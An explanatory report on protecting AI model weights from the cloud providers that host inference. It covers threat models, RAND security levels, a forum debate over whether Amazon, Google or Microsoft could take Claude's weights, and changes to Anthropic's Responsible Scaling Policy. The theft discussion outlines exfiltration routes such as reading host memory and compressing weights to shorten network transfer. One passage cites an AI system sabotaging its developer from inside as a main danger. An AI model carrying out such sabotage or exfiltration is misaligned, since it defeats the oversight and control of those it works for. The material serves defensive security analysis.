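# Securing AI model weights against the third-party providers that run them

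## Who holds a model's weights when another company runs it

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A large language model turns text into numbers, repeatedly multiplies them by its weights, and turns the result back into text. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. The company that trained the model, its developer, often does this on machines that belong to another company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out such machines and also sell access to other firms' models through their own services. In both cases, a copy of the weights is stored in a data centre that the developer does not control. The security problem is whether the developer can keep that copy from the hosting company (the provider), the provider's staff, and anyone who has broken into the provider's systems.

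Weights get so much attention because they contain nearly everything expensive about a model in one object. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the computing power to run the model, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the architecture, meaning the order and layout of the calculations, which the thief might work out from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, also by RAND, notes that training tricks and research ideas, unlike weights, are spread over code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of them away.

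Stealing weights means copying them, so the developer's own file stays where it was. The developer can't cancel a stolen model the way it could cancel a stolen password, because the model runs on any suitable hardware without contacting its developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that many safeguards reside in the weights or in closely coupled parts of the model, so a thief could strip them out and pass on an unrestricted version. Legal takedown requests offer some help. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well these requests can work. But a takedown reaches only the copies somebody can find, and a government or criminal group with its own hardware can ignore it. RAND counted one case by 2024, arguably two, in which a leading model had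 "irreversibly leaked", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed public case of outright theft as of December 2025.

The weights file is large, but its size would do little to stop someone with physical access from copying it. The size is the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the bits used to store each one. One trillion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a single drive. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models of its time at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Developers also shrink the file by using fewer bits per parameter. The larger version of OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, whose weights are public, has 116.83 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file, or about 4.5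 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion parameters take up a little over half a terabyte.

### The path of the weights

A developer normally keeps a finished model's weights encrypted in its storage. There may also be stray copies. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a habit the speaker expects to fade. To run the model at a provider, the developer sends the weights over an encrypted connection to the provider's storage, where they are also kept encrypted.

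The key is stored separately in a key management system (KMS), a service that checks each request against a policy before allowing a key to be used. Often one key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays inside the KMS, encrypts the first.

When a server starts up, a program on the host (the ordinary computer that the accelerator chips plug into) fetches the encrypted file, gets permission from the KMS, and decrypts the weights into the host's memory. It then copies them into the memory of the accelerators, usually GPUs, which do the model's calculations. The larger *gpt-oss* model fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. A 1-terabyte model needs at least thirteen of those GPUs, so its weights are split across a group of chips, and each additional group serving the model holds another full copy.

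In an ordinary deployment, weights are encrypted in storage and in transit, then decrypted in host memory. Ordinary encryption has to be removed before the model runs because each multiplication needs the weight's actual value. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. OpenAI's 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes weights as "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used". A RAND table of security controls for deployed models lists encryption at rest and in transit but nothing for weights in use.

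The weights also stay exposed for a long time. A server decrypts them once and keeps them readable for as long as it runs, because it needs them to produce every new word of output. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, contrasts training, which usually runs on purpose-built and tightly controlled clusters, with inference, which is spread across rented accelerators and shared data centres and uses the same unchanged file for millions of requests. Special hardware can delay decryption until the weights reach an isolated area designed to be unreadable by the host's administrators. OpenAI's 2024 proposals included keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. Without such hardware, whoever controls the host can read the weights.

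### Four arrangements

Control of the host depends on who controls the building, the firmware (the low-level code that starts a machine and manages its parts beneath the operating system), the inference software, and the keys.

| Arrangement | Building | Firmware | Inference software | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | Developer | Developer, relying on what hardware makers supply | Developer | Developer |
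| Rented hardware | Provider | Provider | Developer | Developer sets the policy; the provider may run the KMS |
| Managed service | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider's service must be able to decrypt, whoever set the policy |
| Customer's premises | Customer | Customer | Developer supplies it, customer runs it | Developer can hold them back until start-up |

When a developer rents hardware, it runs its own software on the provider's machines. Whether the provider can access or interfere with that software depends on what its staff can do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even where staff cannot log in to a customer's virtual machine, there is typically still a control plane, a set of administrative interfaces through which someone can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure the machine, including its security policies.

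The most convenient place to keep the decryption keys is the provider's own key management service (KMS), but the provider has physical and network access to it and could bypass its policy. A developer can instead run a KMS on its own machine, perhaps hosted at a different company. The developer then has a log of every decryption and can take the KMS offline whenever no server needs to start. In ordinary inference, this doesn't keep the weights from the provider once a server has started, because they are then decrypted in the provider's hardware. A third option is to run the KMS inside the isolated hardware area, which only makes sense if the developer is also using that hardware to protect the weights.

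In a managed service, the provider also operates the inference software. Because the provider's own program loads the weights, no one there has to break into anything to access them. The developer has in effect given a second company a working copy and relies on that company's internal rules and the contract to protect it. Such sharing predates today's models. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it did not distribute unreleased weights outside OpenAI and its technology partner Microsoft.

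A customer that runs the model on its own premises is in the same position as a provider. A bank or ministry, for example, controls the machines in its server room and physical access to them, and the developer may have no staff on site. Most of what follows about providers also applies to these customers.

### Five attackers

"Theft by the provider" covers several quite different events.

The smallest attacker is a single insider at the provider, an employee who acts without the company's approval. Access depends on the job. A technician may handle the machines all day without having a login, while an administrator may have powerful control-plane rights and never enter the building. The insider's motive could be money, a grudge, or a belief that the model ought to be public. The insider could also be recruited by someone with a different motive. RAND stresses that recruiters need not reveal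 who they work for and can fit the story to the employee, such as by telling someone who wants more openness in AI that the plan will promote it. An insider on site could simply copy the weights to a USB drive, which is why *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) excludes physical insiders from its model of a thief who must smuggle weights out over the network.

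Insiders who collude can get past controls that assume two people won't conspire, such as requiring a colleague to approve each sensitive action. One might administer the key management system (KMS) while another services the hosts. Their purposes are probably the same as a lone insider's, but a group is more likely to have an outside organiser. RAND describes capable states training people before they apply for sensitive jobs. Since many employers screen for similar things, one trained candidate can suit many of them.

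Provider-directed theft is theft that the provider's management orders or approves. The attacker owns the building, installs the firmware, keeps the access logs and employs the people who would normally report a theft. The motive is likely commercial. Some large providers train their own models, and according to *CloakLM*, a competitor with stolen weights could reuse, fine-tune or serve the model at negligible marginal cost. Management could also want a copy only to study it, which would leave the developer far less evidence of the theft.

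An outsider who breaks into the provider gains the rights of whatever account or machine they capture. With an administrator's account, they can do most of what the administrator can, except physically remove a drive. Criminals would presumably want to sell the model or extort the developer, and a foreign intelligence service would want to use it. Either would have to move a very large file past network monitoring. Brown and colleagues find that this offers limited protection, because a thief willing to spend some effort repairing the model afterwards could compress it 16 to 100 times with little loss. They estimate that this would cut the transfer from months to days. They ran the main experiments on small models, so the figure for a frontier model is an extrapolation.

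Finally, a state can compel the provider or infiltrate it. Infiltration resembles one of the cases above, with a larger budget. Under compulsion, the provider's own lawyers and engineers carry out the state's order, so the state has as much access as management does. RAND notes that governments may require a supplier's cooperation by law or arrange it by secret agreement, and it lists military seizure as the extreme case. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. A state would want the weights for strategic reasons. *AI Security Priorities* argues that a successful theft could wipe out years of technological lead. RAND also warns that most of its analysis assumes a foreign state working in secret, and that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services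 have a history of using state power for such operations at home.

### What "robust" means

Given that range, a statement that a deployment is "robust to theft by the provider" means little unless it specifies the attacker, their initial access, the effort they spend, and their chance of being detected. A usable claim might be that a single technician with unescorted access to the racks, working for a month with $50,000 of equipment, has less than a 5% chance of leaving with a complete copy, and that the developer would learn of the attempt within a day in nine cases out of ten. (These numbers are invented, and a real claim would need evidence for each.) The same deployment might completely fail to prevent theft by the technician's employer.

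An attacker's effort includes the number of attempts they make. RAND's experts scored the chance that a single operation succeeds, and the report cautions that the combined chance is higher when many attempts are likely. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is about 64%.

Detection is mostly useful before the copy is complete. In a simple formula used by Brown and colleagues, if the defender has a fixed probability *p* of noticing the theft on any given day and the transfer takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* at 1%, a 100-day transfer succeeds 37% of the time and a 5-day transfer 95% of the time. A 1% daily detection rate hardly affects an insider who fills a drive during one shift. Detection after the fact may still deter people who fear prison, but it does not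 recover the weights. The developer also has to learn of the theft, which is harder when the provider directs it, because the provider owns the cameras and most of the logs.

Such claims are usually expressed using RAND's five security levels, which the 2024 report defines by the attackers a system can likely stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts. SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including top states that can each run more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" them. RAND called SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, but its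 *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) holds that purpose-built inference sites can reach that level with proven technology if they have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The scale is awkward to apply to providers because it combines money, skill and existing access into one ranking, so a hosting company with complete control of the machines but no special hacking talent has no obvious place on it. SL2 also treats the provider as part of the defence, since storing weights in a standard cloud provider's data centre satisfies its requirement for guarded premises.

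## The argument that a hosting company could take the weights

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Amazon, Google or Microsoft could take the weights of Anthropic's Claude models if a senior executive ordered it. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for handling models that may be dangerous.) His subject is therefore provider-directed theft. The argument has four premises:

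1. A developer's weight security is at most as good as the security of the companies that host the weights.
2. Claude's weights sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines and have the access logs altered.
4. A competent team with that access could read the weights from a running machine without much difficulty.

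If all four premises hold, a hosting company could take the weights. Habryka adds a premise about what Anthropic had promised and concludes that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He reasons from public information and tested none of this on a real server. In the comments below the post, he calls his view a best guess after "a few dozen hours" of thought.

### Which premises are guesses

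The claim that the weights can be at most as secure as the provider is almost a matter of logic. Theft through the provider is one way to lose the weights, so the total chance of losing them is at least the chance of losing them that way. If that chance is 5%, better security at the developer's own offices can't bring the total below 5%.

A stronger reading is that anyone who controls the provider automatically gets the weights. That follows only if the developer has no protection that still works once the provider turns hostile. If the hardware kept the weights unreadable to the company that owned it, their safety would depend on the chip maker's security and the developer's software, and much less on the provider's honesty. The argument therefore needs the technical premise about reading a running machine as well as the deductive premise.

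The premise about where the weights are stored is an inference from sales information. Customers could buy Claude in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and on the day of the post Anthropic announced that Microsoft would offer it too. This is imperfect evidence of location, because a provider can accept a request in one region and run the model in another. But the exact number of sites doesn't much matter, because the argument requires only one data centre where the team can work.

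The word "ordinary" matters more. Habryka infers from the number of regions that these sites lack the precautions of high-security government clouds. He thinks it "quite unlikely" that Anthropic has its own cameras there, or tamper-proof records of who has touched the machines. Even if it had them, he adds, Anthropic could do little to confirm that the provider was telling the truth about where the servers were, how they were wired, and what the cameras covered. I think this last point is the most useful in the post, because it applies to almost any monitoring a provider installs for a customer.

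Habryka's claims about what an executive could arrange are guesses about how large companies work. Habryka suggests that staff could make small changes to the access logs, or that the provider could start a new server on a machine the team chooses. Both sound plausible for a company that runs its own logging and decides which machine each customer gets. But an executive would need other people to carry out the order, and Habryka doesn't estimate how many, or how many of them would have to know its purpose. These numbers affect whether the theft would work and whether it would stay secret.

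The technical premise rests on the general principle that it is very hard to protect a computer's memory from someone who has the computer. Habryka also relies on the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on confidential inference, a method that keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside isolated hardware. He says most of the paper's recommendations were not standard practice in data centres, and he takes its framing and timing as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts did not meet them.

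The paper is reasonable but weak evidence that Claude's servers lacked extra protection. A company might publish a design because it hasn't built the system, is halfway through building it, or has finished and wants others to follow. Anthropic's accompanying post called confidential inference "a set of tools we can use", which doesn't show whether Anthropic was using them on any particular machine. The paper is better evidence that ordinary servers need extra protection.

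Even if each of the three factual premises is likely, the chance that all three hold can be much lower. For illustration, if each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Kasten's demand for a specific attack

A version of this dispute had taken place a couple of months earlier, when Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, posted a short note saying that Anthropic wasn't meeting its security standard. Dave Kasten, who works in AI policy advocacy, objected in *davekasten's shortform* that readers had to accept this claim blindly. He pointed out that Anthropic routinely talks about insiders at its compute providers as a threat, and he asked what exactly Anthropic was failing to defend against.

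Stein-Perlman agreed that the dispute depended on whether Anthropic had dealt with such insiders. He guessed that the company wouldn't claim to have done so, beyond what its security standard implied, and would say either that the threat was out of scope or "oops". Another commenter supported him for a slightly different reason, writing that, based on public information, it would be really hard for Anthropic to be secure against a provider and implausible that it had "justified confidence" that it was.

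Habryka then gave the argument that Kasten had found missing. He said that Anthropic sends its weights to providers for inference, that the weights have to be decrypted there at least temporarily, and that defending them from someone with unlimited access to the hardware is "close to impossible". He cited the confidential inference paper as a list of changes providers would need to make before a developer could stop relying on their good behaviour.

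Kasten accepted that providers often don't offer that kind of arrangement, which security engineers call zero trust. He said this was "just not news", because companies make up for it with compensating controls, which are other technical and organisational measures that reduce the same risk. For example, Anthropic might work hard to check that Amazon's processes work against Amazon's own insiders. Amazon might also have given Anthropic enough surveillance inside its data centres to keep the risk low, though Kasten said this example was illustrative and he wasn't claiming it was true.

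Kasten also asked which class of attack Habryka expected, and why the existing controls would fail to stop it. As he understood it, the weights were running inside "a fairly locked down trusted execution environment" (isolated hardware) in a guarded building, and a separate tamper-resistant device released keys only when needed. He added that the same providers hold top-secret data for the US government, so they presumably have some of the best defences against insiders anywhere.

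Habryka replied with a scenario in which an executive decides to get a copy of the weights, and people with access to an inference server manipulate the hardware to extract them. He said they could do this by reading the memory, among many other options. He also said that normal commercial data centres were not built like top-secret ones, and that as far as he knew, Claude ran in the normal ones. According to Habryka, nobody he had talked to in computer security thought that data in memory at a normal data centre would be safe from the executives who ran it.

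Kasten's compensating controls work much better against a lone insider than against the attacker Habryka describes. Suppose a data centre requires two people to open a rack, records every visit, and sends the recording to a security team. A technician who wants to steal something has to deceive a colleague and the security team, but an executive can choose both people and tell the security team that the visit is authorised. The controls help against an executive only if somebody in the chain refuses or the record goes to someone outside the executive's control. Kasten's surveillance example would meet the second condition if Anthropic ran the surveillance, but Anthropic would still have to confirm what the cameras were pointed at, which is the problem Habryka raises.

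The top-secret example is similarly limited because it doesn't show what the provider does in its commercial regions. It suggests that a provider knows how to guard against its own staff when a customer pays for that protection and can inspect the result. The US government can also prosecute a provider, or withdraw far more business from it than an AI company could.

Habryka left a lot unproved. He didn't identify the processors or accelerators on which Claude ran, name an attack that works on them, or say what it would cost. He said going into the technical reasons would mean restating half the state of the art in computer security. But "unlimited hardware access" covers many tasks. Because a large model is split across accelerators, attackers who read one component may get only a fraction of the file. An attack that works in a laboratory may also crash a production server, and a developer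 that watches its own servers closely could notice one disappearing. A provider with time and spare machines can practise, which helps a good deal, but his phrase "without too much difficulty" leaves out the people and money this takes.

Kasten did not prove that the controls he described existed, and he prefaced his account of the hardware by saying it was only his understanding. He also conceded that Amazon and Microsoft employ former government hackers who used to attack zero-trust networks as part of their job, so even a developer with such a network shouldn't assume it is safe from them.

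Habryka offered Kasten a bet at 2:1 that an independent expert they both trusted would say Anthropic probably wasn't robust to this kind of insider. Someone offering those odds needs to win about two times in three to break even. The offer therefore reflects how confident he was in what an expert would say, which is only indirect evidence of whether the theft would work. He had also asked one or two Anthropic employees, who gave him no sign that they thought the company was robust, but he said they weren't up to date on the matter and didn't want to commit themselves.

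Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's policy, was inclined to disagree in the discussion of the November post. He guessed that people who could log in to the same machines, but had no authorised access to the weights, would find it quite difficult to extract them, but said he wasn't personally confident of that. A commenter also cited Amazon's claim that its servers don't let staff log in to customers' systems. Both replies are mainly about logical access, while Habryka's argument is mainly about physical access. I don't think anyone in these exchanges showed that the theft would be easy or that it would fail. Habryka has the stronger case on one point, because controls that the provider operates are poor evidence against theft that it directs.

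### Would an executive want to?

Habryka put the chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of this work at about 50%. He put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. He called the threat not particularly likely but "also not an implausible one", and expected that discovery would cause a scandal on roughly the scale of Volkswagen's. (Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that made them pass emissions tests while polluting far more on the road.)

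Neither figure comes from a model or a count of past cases. It's also unclear how they combine. If 6% is the overall chance, it already allows for companies that have no capable team. If it is the chance given that a capable team exists, the overall chance is nearer 3%. Either way, the figure describes willingness to try, so the chance of a successful theft is lower.

Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners with executive approval. He also doubted that executives would approve such theft, at least until AI capabilities were "far beyond today's". He was writing about the models of November 2025, and he acknowledged that his doubt gets weaker as models become more valuable.

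But a provider may not need a standing espionage team. Large cloud companies already pay people to attack their own systems, and the former government hackers Kasten mentions have similar skills. An executive could in principle assemble a small group for one operation. So Karnofsky could be right that no such team exists, and a provider could still have the capability. The harder part would be finding skilled people who would agree to commit a crime against a customer and keep quiet about it.

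The entrepreneur Max Hodak made the deterrence argument more forcefully in an exchange with Habryka on Twitter. He thought the theft would almost certainly be a felony, with prison for executives and probably a criminal prosecution of the company. Discovery would reduce Microsoft's market value by far more than the weights could add, he argued, and would permanently damage the company. He thought there was about zero chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American corporate customers, and he rejected the idea that executives would treat the matter as an expected-value calculation.

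Habryka answered that executives under enough pressure do sometimes commit felonies and go to jail. He said Volkswagen's managers committed straightforward fraud with, as far as he could tell, much less to gain. The example undermines the view that a large company would never commit such a crime, but it is little evidence of how often companies do, since many others may have had a similar opportunity and didn't take it. Volkswagen also deceived regulators and car buyers, whereas a cloud company would be robbing a large customer in a business that depends on customers trusting it with their data.

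The provider may also have a financial stake in the developer whose weights it could steal. In *Anthropic’s Compute Speedrun*, saanyaojha describes the big cloud companies as financiers and landlords of the AI economy as well as suppliers. A provider that harmed a developer by stealing its weights would lose rent from that developer and, if it had invested, part of its investment. These losses reduce the gain from theft even if nobody discovers it.

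### A break-even calculation

Hodak rejected this way of thinking, but Habryka offered him a hypothetical that shows what deterrence depends on. In it, at least 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best frontier model, stealing Anthropic's weights would make Microsoft at least 10% more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Habryka agreed that stealing the weights didn't look like a good bet at the time, but thought that similar conditions could arise within months.

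If "10% more likely" means 10 percentage points, the round numbers give an expected gain of 0.30 × 0.10, or 3% of market value. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is $90 billion. The expected loss is the chance of being caught times the share of market value the company would lose as a result. At a 10% chance of being caught, the theft has a positive expected value on these assumptions only if being caught would cost the company less than 30% of its market value.

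Let *s* be the share of the company's market value that depends on having the best model, *d* the increase in its chance of having the best model if it takes the weights, and *q* its chance of being caught. The company breaks even if being caught would cost it *s* × *d* / *q* of its market value. If this figure is high, only a very damaging scandal would deter the company.

| Value at stake (*s*) | Added chance of the best model (*d*) | Chance of capture (*q*) | Expected gain | Break-even cost of capture |
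|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 points | 10% | 3% | 30% |
| 30% | 10 points | 3% | 3% | 100% |
| 30% | 10 points | 33% | 3% | 9% |
| 30% | 2 points | 10% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 10% | 10 points | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 2 points | 33% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

If the chance of being caught is below 3%, then on Habryka's other numbers even the risk of losing the entire company would not outweigh the gain. If all three inputs are less favorable to the thief, as in the last row, a scandal that cut the share price by 1% would be enough to deter it. So Hodak's claim that the downside far exceeds the upside holds for some ordinary inputs but not others. No one in the exchange had measurements of any of these inputs.

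The increase in the chance of having the best model is probably the easiest input to overestimate. A stolen model is already finished, and the thief's competitors, including the victim, are training the next one. The thief would have to learn enough from the weights to improve its own models, or secretly use the stolen model to help train them. The estimate also depends on whether "10% more likely" means 10 percentage points or a relative increase of 10%. If Microsoft started with a 30% chance of having the best model, the relative increase would add only 3 points. The expected gain would then fall to 0.9% of market value and the break-even cost to 9%.

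The chance of capture depends heavily on how many people know about the theft. If twenty people know and each independently has a 2% chance of eventually revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 33%, the figure given in the table. A small team can copy the weights, but using them to build a better product involves many more people, so the steps that make the theft profitable also make it harder to hide. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could benefit much from the theft at a 10% risk of capture.

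The calculation also assumes the company is indifferent between a sure outcome and a gamble with the same average, but most boards would want an expected gain well above break-even before risking a third of the company. It further assumes that the theft works and that the company keeps the benefit even if it is caught, although a court might well order it to stop using anything it had built from the weights.

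It also leaves out the risk of prison, which falls on individuals. An executive with $100 million in company shares would expect to gain $3 million from the 3% rise, but would face a 10% chance of a criminal trial. Few people that rich would take that risk. However, a manager who expects to lose their job unless the next model succeeds may be willing to take it, and may not tell the board. Fraud of this kind can therefore appeal to the person able to order it even when shareholders should expect to lose from it.

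### Adding providers

A developer that uses several hosts gives more companies the opportunity to steal the weights. If each of *n* providers independently has a chance *p* of stealing them in a year, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an illustrative 2% a year for each provider, that probability is 5.9% for three providers and 11.4% for six. Habryka's 6% for three companies implies about 2% for each, although his figure is the probability that at least one would consider an attempt worthwhile.

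Six is a realistic number of suppliers. saanyaojha lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft's Azure, the data-centre company Fluidstack and SpaceX among Anthropic's sources of computing power in May 2026. sensemaker's *Anthropic's compute week* says the SpaceX agreement covers all of the Colossus 1 site in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and cites a Bloomberg report of a $1.8 billion deal with a sixth supplier, the network company Akamai. Neither newsletter establishes which of these sites hold Claude's weights, so some of the six suppliers may not host them.

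The formula assumes that each provider's chance of stealing the weights is independent of the others', which is doubtful here. A sudden jump in the value of the best model, or the discovery of a hardware flaw that makes theft easy everywhere, could tempt every provider at once. Suppose any given year has a 10% chance of being so competitive that each provider has a 20% chance of stealing the weights, and that in other years none of them would try. Each provider's average chance is still 2% a year, but the chance that at least one steals the weights is lower than the formula gives.

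| How the risks are related | One provider | Three providers | Six providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steal or none do | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| One year in ten is dangerous for all | 2% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Independent | 2% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| No two ever steal in the same year | 2% | 6% | 12% |

Shared causes make it less likely that any theft occurs, but more likely that several occur in the same year. This is only a little comforting for a developer, because one complete copy is usually enough to do the damage.

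The providers also don't all have the same motive. A company that trains its own frontier models has more use for a rival's weights than one that only rents out machines. If three hosts each have a 2% chance of taking the weights and three more each have a 0.2% chance, the chance that at least one of the six does is 6.4%, barely more than the 5.9% for the first three alone. The ranking could be completely different for break-ins by outsiders, which depend on how well each host defends itself. Habryka wrote in a postscript that he suspected adding Microsoft had opened Claude's weights to a wider set of outside attackers, because he understood its data-centre security to be generally worse than Amazon's or Google's. He said he was "really not confident" of this.

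A year without a reported attempt is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of an attempt during the year was 6%, and only one attempt in five would become public within the year. The absence of a report should then lower the estimated probability that an attempt took place from 6% to 4.9%.

### Possible, likely, and a broken promise

People in these discussions often switched between three claims that each need different evidence: that a provider could steal the weights, that a provider probably will, and that Anthropic had broken a commitment.

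Whether theft is possible depends on the machines and who controls them, so the executives' motives and Hodak's argument about felonies are irrelevant. A developer could refute the claim that theft is possible by showing that even the machine's owner can't read the weights. Habryka's argument makes it reasonable to assume by default that theft is possible on ordinary servers, but it doesn't show how much work the theft would take.

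Theft is likely only if the hosting company has a motive as well as the ability, and Habryka didn't claim that it was likely. He put the chance of an attempt in the coming year at 6%. A 6% annual chance of losing something so expensive to make would still justify spending a lot on protection, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down.

Whether a developer has broken its commitment depends on what it promised. If it promised to withstand a certain class of attacker, being vulnerable to that class breaks the promise even if no such attacker ever tries. Habryka could therefore call theft unlikely and still accuse Anthropic of a violation, because its policy named "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers it would protect against and made no exception for teams with little reason to attack. But if the policy excluded a provider's executives, for instance by counting them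 as "insiders" (which Habryka took to be Anthropic's position), their ability to steal the weights would not break the commitment.

Kasten was right to ask for a specific attack from a critic who says that theft would succeed. But a company that publicly says it is protected also bears a burden of proof, and the commenter who asked about justified confidence was right to expect reasons. Habryka's accusation concerns version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, and was in force when Habryka wrote. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July, so a finding that it broke the 2025 policy would not establish what the company promises now.

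## What developers promise and disclose about weight security

The accusation that Anthropic broke its promise depends on the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under that policy, if Anthropic's tests could not rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic science training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the company had to apply stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These protections covered both misuse by customers and theft. The part on theft, the ASL-3 Security Standard, required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling, and its last resort was to delete the weights.

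Anthropic specified which groups it meant by "most attackers". It promised protection against hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that attack broadly with known techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, including those that work by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from flaws nobody else knows about. It excluded them because it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. So a government that forced a provider to hand over the weights would probably fall outside the promise, whether or not the promise covers the provider's own staff.

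The standard also applied to weights held by other companies, such as Amazon. Anthropic had to model the threats, follow recognised security frameworks and plan audits. It then had to document how all relevant models would meet those criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". But Anthropic only had to explain this in an internal Safeguards Report, and it promised to publish just a summary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decided whether the explanation was good enough.

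### The footnote that changed in May 2025

Anthropic narrowed the promise further in a footnote to the words "internal employees". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on March 31, promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which replaced it on May 14, promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk and excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised.

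The new footnote defined sophistication by access, not skill. It counted insiders as sophisticated if they had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could ask for temporary access to them, and as basic otherwise. In practice, the footnote excluded the people who could most easily take the weights, including any engineer with a login to the inference servers, however unskilled.

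Anthropic still had controls on employees who could request time-limited access to its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's account of how it put the standard into practice, describes them. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. But Anthropic no longer promised that such rules would be enough to stop these employees from stealing the weights.

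Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog on the last page of version 2.2. It argued that the weapons risk comes from large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the model don't change the risk much. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic said the main danger was an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which generally doesn't involve stolen weights.

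Anthropic's argument about weapons also has to assume that an insider would keep stolen weights or sell them to a few buyers, or that insiders who would publish them are very rare. If a thief publishes the weights, one theft can give a large number of people a model without safeguards. Anthropic can't recall a published file, whereas it can block a jailbreak after discovering it.

Eight days after version 2.2 took effect, Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3 protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The next day, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements". Anthropic had presented the change as minor. Greenblatt was unsure that it was, because outsiders didn't know what fraction of employees could get the relevant access, and Anthropic hadn't explained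 what counted as a system that processes model weights.

The timing suggests that Anthropic could not have shown that it met the older wording. If it had been confident of stopping employees with access, it would have had little reason to rewrite the footnote that week. A more innocent explanation is that someone preparing for the launch read the footnote closely and noticed that it promised more than the company had ever intended. Under either explanation, the promise in force until May 14 went beyond the actual protection. The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic's rules required it to publish any change before it took effect and record it in a changelog, and the company did record this one, but its policy page called the change "a minor revision".

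### Whether a provider's staff are insiders

The footnote defined two kinds of insider but not "insider" itself. This mattered when Habryka accused Anthropic of failing to protect Claude from theft ordered by an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If those companies' staff count as insiders, version 2.2 doesn't promise protection against the ones with access to the right machines. If they count as outsiders, a team working for the executive looks like a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic had promised to withstand.

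Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors. He said that everyone he had talked to about the policy read it that way, roughly 5 to 15 people, many with some security background. The policy's wording supports this reading well. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and in the changelog Anthropic justifies the exclusion by referring to a small number of "employees". In the policy's baseline standard for less dangerous models, Anthropic put reviews of vendors and suppliers under "supply chain" and its insider risk programme under "workforce".

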